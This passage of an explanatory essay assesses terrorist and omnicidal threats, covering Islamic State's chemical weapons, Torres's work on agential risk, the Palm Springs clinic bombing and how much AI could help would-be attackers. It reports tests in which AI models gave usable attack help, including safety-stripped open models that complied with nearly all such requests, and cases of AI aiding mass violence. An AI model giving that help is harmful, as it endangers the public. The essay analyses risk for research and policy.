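Unlike Aum, Islamic State controlled its own territory. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Its forerunner, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had put chlorine in bombs in 2006 and 2007, but a CIA officer who worked against the bombers said the deaths came from the blasts, not the chlorine. Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times and also made mustard gas, though at lower concentrations than those used in the First World War. It was fighting on several fronts, so its results may understate what such a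 group could do if left alone.

Ackerman and Jacome concluded in 2018 that a true weapon of mass destruction was out of terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios. Attackers might release toxic chemicals or highly radioactive material from a site near a city or, much less likely, acquire a working nuclear or biological weapon from a state. In each case, others would already have done the difficult work of producing the material or weapon. The incidents in the POICN database are consistent with this conclusion, since 400 of the 517 involved chemical agents, which are generally the easiest to obtain or make. Biological agents were involved in 107, radiological ones in 55 and nuclear ones in 18, with some incidents counted more than once.

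Ackerman and Jacome did not expect the barriers to building weapons of mass destruction to last. Production equipment was becoming smaller, safer and easier to buy, and online courses were spreading basic technical knowledge. A single success, even a lucky one, could also encourage imitators by showing it was possible. Some armed groups have already completed complex engineering projects. The Provisional IRA made its own mortars, and the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, built submarines in the jungle. Ackerman and Jacome thought groups could manage such projects if they had money, expertise, a safe place to work and a willingness to learn.

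### What AI could change

AI mainly supplies knowledge, and Mueller's list can be used to estimate roughly how much that would help someone build a nuclear bomb. Only about two of the 20 steps concern the design and manufacture of the device. If AI made both of them certain to succeed, and every other step still had a 50 percent chance, the odds of completing all 20 would improve from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 260,000. If AI also made a specialist team unnecessary, three more steps would disappear (recruiting the team, moving it to the workshop and keeping it quiet), and the odds would be about 1 in 33,000. The plotters would still have to obtain uranium, which a chatbot can't supply.

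Biological weapons are more worrying, because many of the obstacles that Ackerman and Jacome describe are matters of laboratory skill. How far AI lowers them depends on how much of that skill is tacit. When an experiment fails, a beginner can ask a model follow-up questions and get some of the help that a teacher could give but a manual couldn't. The beginner still has to do the experiment.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian write that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A month later, Stanford University scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses. None was a pathogen, and experts made them in a proper laboratory.

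Byman and Subrahmanian still expect the overall effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists tend to stick with methods that work, and guns and bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. A failed experiment can expose a whole network. The need for tacit knowledge, materials and laboratories remains a serious constraint on biological weapons, and AI cannot supply the trust and organisation that a complex plot requires. They think AI will most likely make less skilled attackers modestly better at planning attacks.

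This forecast seems reasonable for the typical terrorist. It is less reassuring about another group like Aum Shinrikyo, which would already have money, laboratories and scientists, and might get from AI some of the expertise that Aum lacked.

There is now some direct evidence of how much AI models help. For *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find, while 57 percent were full refusals. The models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Two openly released models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

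The test used single questions in English, so a persistent user might get more. But it covered terrorism in general, including knives and guns, and it measured the answers, not what a person could do with them. Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism or other mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. That averages a little over two deaths per case, far below the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

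Organised groups are using AI too. In a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Islamic State members had come to train the group in person, which matters because face-to-face teaching is one of the main ways to pass on practical skill. The study is evidence that militants use AI for more than propaganda, though none of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

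Earlier warnings about terrorists and new technology are a reason to be cautious about the current warnings on AI. Fear that Iraq would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists helped justify the 2003 invasion, but Iraq turned out to have none. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists wanted to launch cyberattacks, yet by mid-2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Many of the warnings about AI come from the heads of AI companies, who know their own systems well but have no special knowledge of terrorists. Still, Aum and Islamic State failed without an expert AI assistant, so their failures are weaker evidence about groups that have one.

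Ackerman and Jacome argue that if only a few groups could ever adopt a dangerous technology, it is more efficient to watch those groups, but if many could adopt it easily, governments should consider controlling the technology itself. Many groups could easily adopt chatbots, but controlling them may already be difficult. One popular website was hosting nearly 369,000 downloadable text-generation models in May 2026, according to CSIS, and developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

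## Would anyone try to kill everyone, and has the question been neglected?

If governments cannot keep a dangerous technology away from everyone who might misuse it, the danger depends heavily on who those people are. Torres (2016) argued in *Agential Risks*, published under the name Phil Torres, that no technology can destroy the world until somebody uses it. Any estimate of the danger therefore has to cover the agent as well as the tool. Torres called the danger from the agent's side "agential risk".

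A shorter article, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, almost everybody has access to weapons that could destroy the planet, but they are all peaceniks. The second has only one such weapon, and the quarter of the population who can get at it are all psychopaths. Someone who only counted weapons would choose to live in the second world.

But the same article contains a calculation that makes motives look less important. Suppose 500 people each have a doomsday button, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 99 percent. Torres accepts that if the technology spreads widely, accidents could be a bigger threat than malice, and in that case the number of people with a button matters more than what they want.

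### Who would press the button?

Torres asks what kind of agent would deliberately press a doomsday button. The 2016 paper lists five types: superintelligent AI, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", who act on private motives.

The evidence for the last type is mostly guesswork. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, and their propane bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if they had gone off. Torres thinks the two would have pressed the button. Harris wrote in his diaries of wanting to kill mankind, which gives that some support. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, wrecked a series of buildings with an armoured bulldozer in 2004 after a zoning dispute. Torres offers him as a model for someone who might attack civilisation without meaning to kill anyone, but Heemeyer's quarrel was with one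 town.

James Lee is a better example because he said what he wanted. He took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and demanded programmes that would persuade people to stop having children. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone.

Torres rules out most terrorists, however. To end the species deliberately, an attacker must accept their own death and want everyone else to die too. Groups with nationalist, separatist or Marxist aims want to change the world, so they need it to continue to exist. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. Jenkins reasons similarly about groups that need an audience and supporters.

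Even among religious groups, Torres found no notable example of one that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves because they expected to board a spacecraft, but they did not try to kill everyone else. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo after the subway attack, concluded that they expected outside forces to cause the apocalypse and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. If he is right, Aum is a weaker example of a group trying to end the world than most accounts suggest.

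Torres expanded the argument in two papers in 2018. *Agential risks and information hazards* set out the framework, and *Who would destroy the world? Omnicidal agents and related phenomena* surveyed real people who had wished for the end of humanity or civilisation. Torres also dropped rogue states from the list of types and added hostile extraterrestrials and "misguided moral actors", people whose ethical theory implies they should end the world.

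*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) sorts people by aim instead of motive. The four aims are to kill a large part of the population, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. People with similar motives can have different aims. The Gaia Liberation Front wanted humans to go extinct for the sake of the planet, while Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society. Only the last aim is omnicidal, so counting everyone with apocalyptic or anti-human beliefs greatly overstates how many people want to kill everyone.

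### Had nobody studied these people?

Torres claims in the abstract of a 2016 paper that "no scholar has yet explored" the agents who might use these technologies. Torres is more careful in the body of the paper, writing that "almost no one" in the existential risk literature had examined them, except for superintelligence. Readers could take this claim of neglect broadly or narrowly.

The claim of neglect is false if taken broadly to mean that nobody had studied people who might want to destroy the world. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton published a book about Aum Shinrikyo in 1999 called *Destroying the World to Save It*. Torres does not cite it but relies on Hoffman and Juergensmeyer, on Jessica Stern and J.M. Berger's book about Islamic State, and on Frances Flannery's *Understanding Apocalyptic Terrorism*, the source of the quotations from Lee and Kaczynski. The subfield that Torres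 proposed to found already had a substantial literature, mostly by scholars of religion and terrorism.

The claim is also too strong if limited to scholars of existential risk. *Catastrophic nuclear terrorism* (Ackerman and Potter, 2008), a 48-page chapter in Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, examines terrorists' motives for using nuclear weapons as well as their ability to get them. Torres's paper cites the book's introduction and its chapter on AI, but not this one. In Torres's defence, the chapter is about a different question, since someone who wants to blow up a city usually doesn't want to end humanity.

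The narrower claim, that few scholars had asked whether terrorists might end humanity, holds up much better. Kallenborn and Ackerman made nearly the same complaint in 2023, and Ackerman told J.T. Stone, in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (2023), that "no one has really taken this topic seriously". Their view is not wholly independent of Torres's, since they cite a 2017 book by Torres and thank Torres for drawing their attention to one of the motives they discuss. Researchers who take up a new topic also have a reason to describe it as unexplored. But Ackerman has studied terrorism for decades and would probably have known if there were much work on the question before then.

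A topic can be neglected because it deserves little attention. The institute IEET published Torres's 2016 paper and, in announcing it, called on existential risk scholars to spend at least as much time on agents as on tools. Ackerman's view gives little support to that call. He told Stone that his paper was "largely a thought experiment" outside the core of his research, and that he would not lose sleep at the moment over terrorists destroying humanity.

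### Why it matters whether one person is enough

Kallenborn and Ackerman are nearly certain that a few people want to exterminate humanity, because there are so many ways to arrive at that wish. Someone might be severely depressed, hear delusional instructions, or work out a private philosophy that leads to it. But Kallenborn and Ackerman also think that one person would find it much harder to cause such a catastrophe than a group would.

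Needing a group rules out most of these people. Ordinary terrorist groups recruit through family ties, romances and the appeal of danger, and few people would agree to the death of everyone on Earth for reasons like those. In most cases the members would have to share a belief that requires it, and few beliefs do. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three candidates:

- **Cathartic utopianism** is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Most believers are content to wait for God or some other outside force to do the destroying. The dangerous minority think they have to do it themselves, and many of those expect a chosen few to survive.
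- **Extreme environmentalism** holds that humanity, or at least civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish. A 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal* appealed for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if it meant that millions of people would die, which is still far short of everyone.
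- **Strong negative utilitarianism** is the view that morality consists of minimising suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R.N. Smart pointed out that it seems to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder", who would end all suffering by painlessly ending all life. Smart meant this as an objection to the theory.

The argument about groups has a gap, because a leader could hide the real aim from followers, who might believe they were working on something less terrible. The argument also depends on how much one person can do alone, and Ackerman told Stone that AI could be a "force multiplier".

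### Three routes to the end of humanity

The most obvious route is an existential attack, in which terrorists try to end humanity themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman think an engineered pathogen is the only existing kind of weapon that terrorists could plausibly make for this purpose, and experts disagree about whether they could. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons. They might instead try to provoke a war between nuclear powers, for example by faking an attack from one on another, but that would depend on political leaders reacting as the terrorists hoped.

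An existential spoiler is an attack on something that protects humanity from another disaster. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of the paper, Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a small spiritual group that drives a truck bomb into the launch site of a mission to deflect an asteroid, which will arrive before the three weeks of repairs are finished. The attack takes no more skill than many real bombers have had, but it threatens humanity only if such an asteroid is already on course to hit Earth. In 2022 astronomers found one large enough to destroy humanity, but they do not expect it to cross Earth's orbit for centuries. Most safeguards are also easier to replace than a rocket just before an impact; governments can hold another climate summit, for example, if terrorists disrupt one.

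Systemic harm is the route that does not require anyone to want to end humanity. A large attack might lead governments to cut spending on other dangers, ban research that would have helped against a natural pandemic, or remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt down the attackers. This extends Mueller's argument that the reaction to terrorism does more damage than the attacks.

Kallenborn and Ackerman compare the routes by the motive and capability they require and by how much they depend on outside circumstances. Their reasoning comes to roughly this:

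| Route | Must the attackers want to end humanity? | Capability needed | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Yes | Extraordinary | Less if the attack is direct; provoking a nuclear war needs a tense crisis and the right reactions |
| Existential spoiler | Not always | Often modest | Another disaster must be close, with no time to repair or replace the safeguard |
| Systemic harm | No | Anything from a crude assassination to a nuclear bomb | Another threat must arrive or grow while governments are distracted, weakened or overreacting |

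The easier an attack is to carry out, the more it tends to depend on luck. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that terrorists could in theory destroy humanity on purpose, but they rate the likelihood of any such attack in the near to medium term as "extremely low". They call their assessment preliminary and do not give a probability.

The table also shows a limit to Torres's approach of searching for people who would press a doomsday button. That search would miss separatists who wreck a peace deal between nuclear powers, or environmentalists who sabotage a geoengineering project because they think it harms nature. Neither group would need to want to kill anyone outside its own conflict.

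### Eighty people

The reassurance depends on how few of the people who want to kill everyone have the means to do it, as an invented example shows. Suppose one person in 100 million wants everyone dead, which is 80 people in a world of eight billion. If one in 10,000 of them has the means, the expected number with both the wish and the means is 0.008, and the chance that even one exists is less than 1 percent. If one in 100 has the means, the expected number is 0.8, and the chance that at least one exists rises to about 55 percent.

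The number of omnicidal people is the same in both cases. Nobody in this debate thinks it is zero, so the skeptics' reassurance depends on how small a share of them have the means. That share could rise a hundredfold if the technology became easier to get and use, even if nobody became more hateful.

The example assumes that the 80 are as likely as anyone else to have the means, which may be wrong. Severe depression or delusions would make it harder to finish a long technical project. But a person who wanted to destroy humanity could choose a career with that in mind. Torres, citing Flannery, notes that well-educated, technologically literate men were the largest group in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, though that movement was not trying to kill everyone.

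If the job takes even two people, the odds drop steeply. Suppose each of the 80 knows 1,000 people picked at random from around the world. The chance that at least two of them know each other is then only about 1 in 2,500. An ideology can raise that chance by giving people who would otherwise never have met a reason to find each other.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and blew himself up. The explosion destroyed the clinic's building, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. It injured four other people, but no patients were at the clinic that day and all the embryos survived, according to KFF Health News' *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation*.

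Federal investigators attributed the attack to antinatalism and "pro-mortalism". Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children, usually because it exposes more people to suffering and death. Bartkus's writings gave this reason, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Most antinatalists reject violence. Pro-mortalists go further and hold that suicide, or on some interpretations murder, can be justified because it spares people future suffering.

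In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, a Truthdig essay from the month after the bombing, Torres calls the combination of these two views "efilism", from "life" spelled backwards. Torres identifies Bartkus as an efilist, and argues that negative utilitarianism underlies the ideology and that its followers would not hesitate to press a button to erase the world. One leading advocate said that if it were possible to end suffering tomorrow, "probably anything is justifiable".

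Two years earlier, Kallenborn and Ackerman had written that no non-state actor had yet explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism, one of the three ideologies, as a platform. That claim now needs qualifying because Bartkus died acting on a belief very close to this theory, although the link between his reported views and the theory is partly Torres's interpretation.

The attack was far from an attempt to kill everyone. Bartkus chose a clinic that helps people have children, on a day when it had no patients, and he killed only himself. Prosecutors later charged a man from Washington State with shipping him large quantities of chemicals for making explosives. If the charge is right, Bartkus had help even with a car bomb.

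Torres estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists in the world. That is several times the 80 people in the invented example, and some of them already talk to one another online. But people who say they would press an imaginary button may not be prepared to hurt anyone, so probably far fewer would act.

### The people who build the button

Torres's Truthdig essay argues that some people in Silicon Valley would welcome the replacement of humanity by "posthumans", such as superintelligent AIs, and that their power makes them a far greater threat than a lone bomber like Bartkus. Torres quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has argued for engineering our extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. But Torres extends the charge to people who have never called for human extinction, arguing that posthumans would have little reason to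 keep humans around. That prediction is weak evidence of what advocates of posthumans want.

Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk, argues in his 2021 article *Agents of Doom* that the danger of catastrophe comes mainly from large institutions, including militaries, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms. Profit and competition lead them to risk a catastrophe they do not want. No individual can build a nuclear arsenal at home, and the United States and Russia own almost 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

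In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model biological risk, and their result supports Kemp on one point. An attacker has to complete a series of difficult steps, much as in Mueller's list for a nuclear bomb, and resources help at each step. Sandberg and Nelson found that a few powerful actors were more likely to complete every step than a much larger number of weak ones. They acknowledged that this could change if technology made the steps considerably easier.

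Torres now thinks researchers should combine the two approaches. Kallenborn and Ackerman's nuclear scenario shows why, since terrorists who wanted a nuclear apocalypse would have to use weapons that governments had built and kept ready to fire. Engineered pathogens fit Kemp's account less well, because the equipment and knowledge needed to make them are spreading beyond large institutions.
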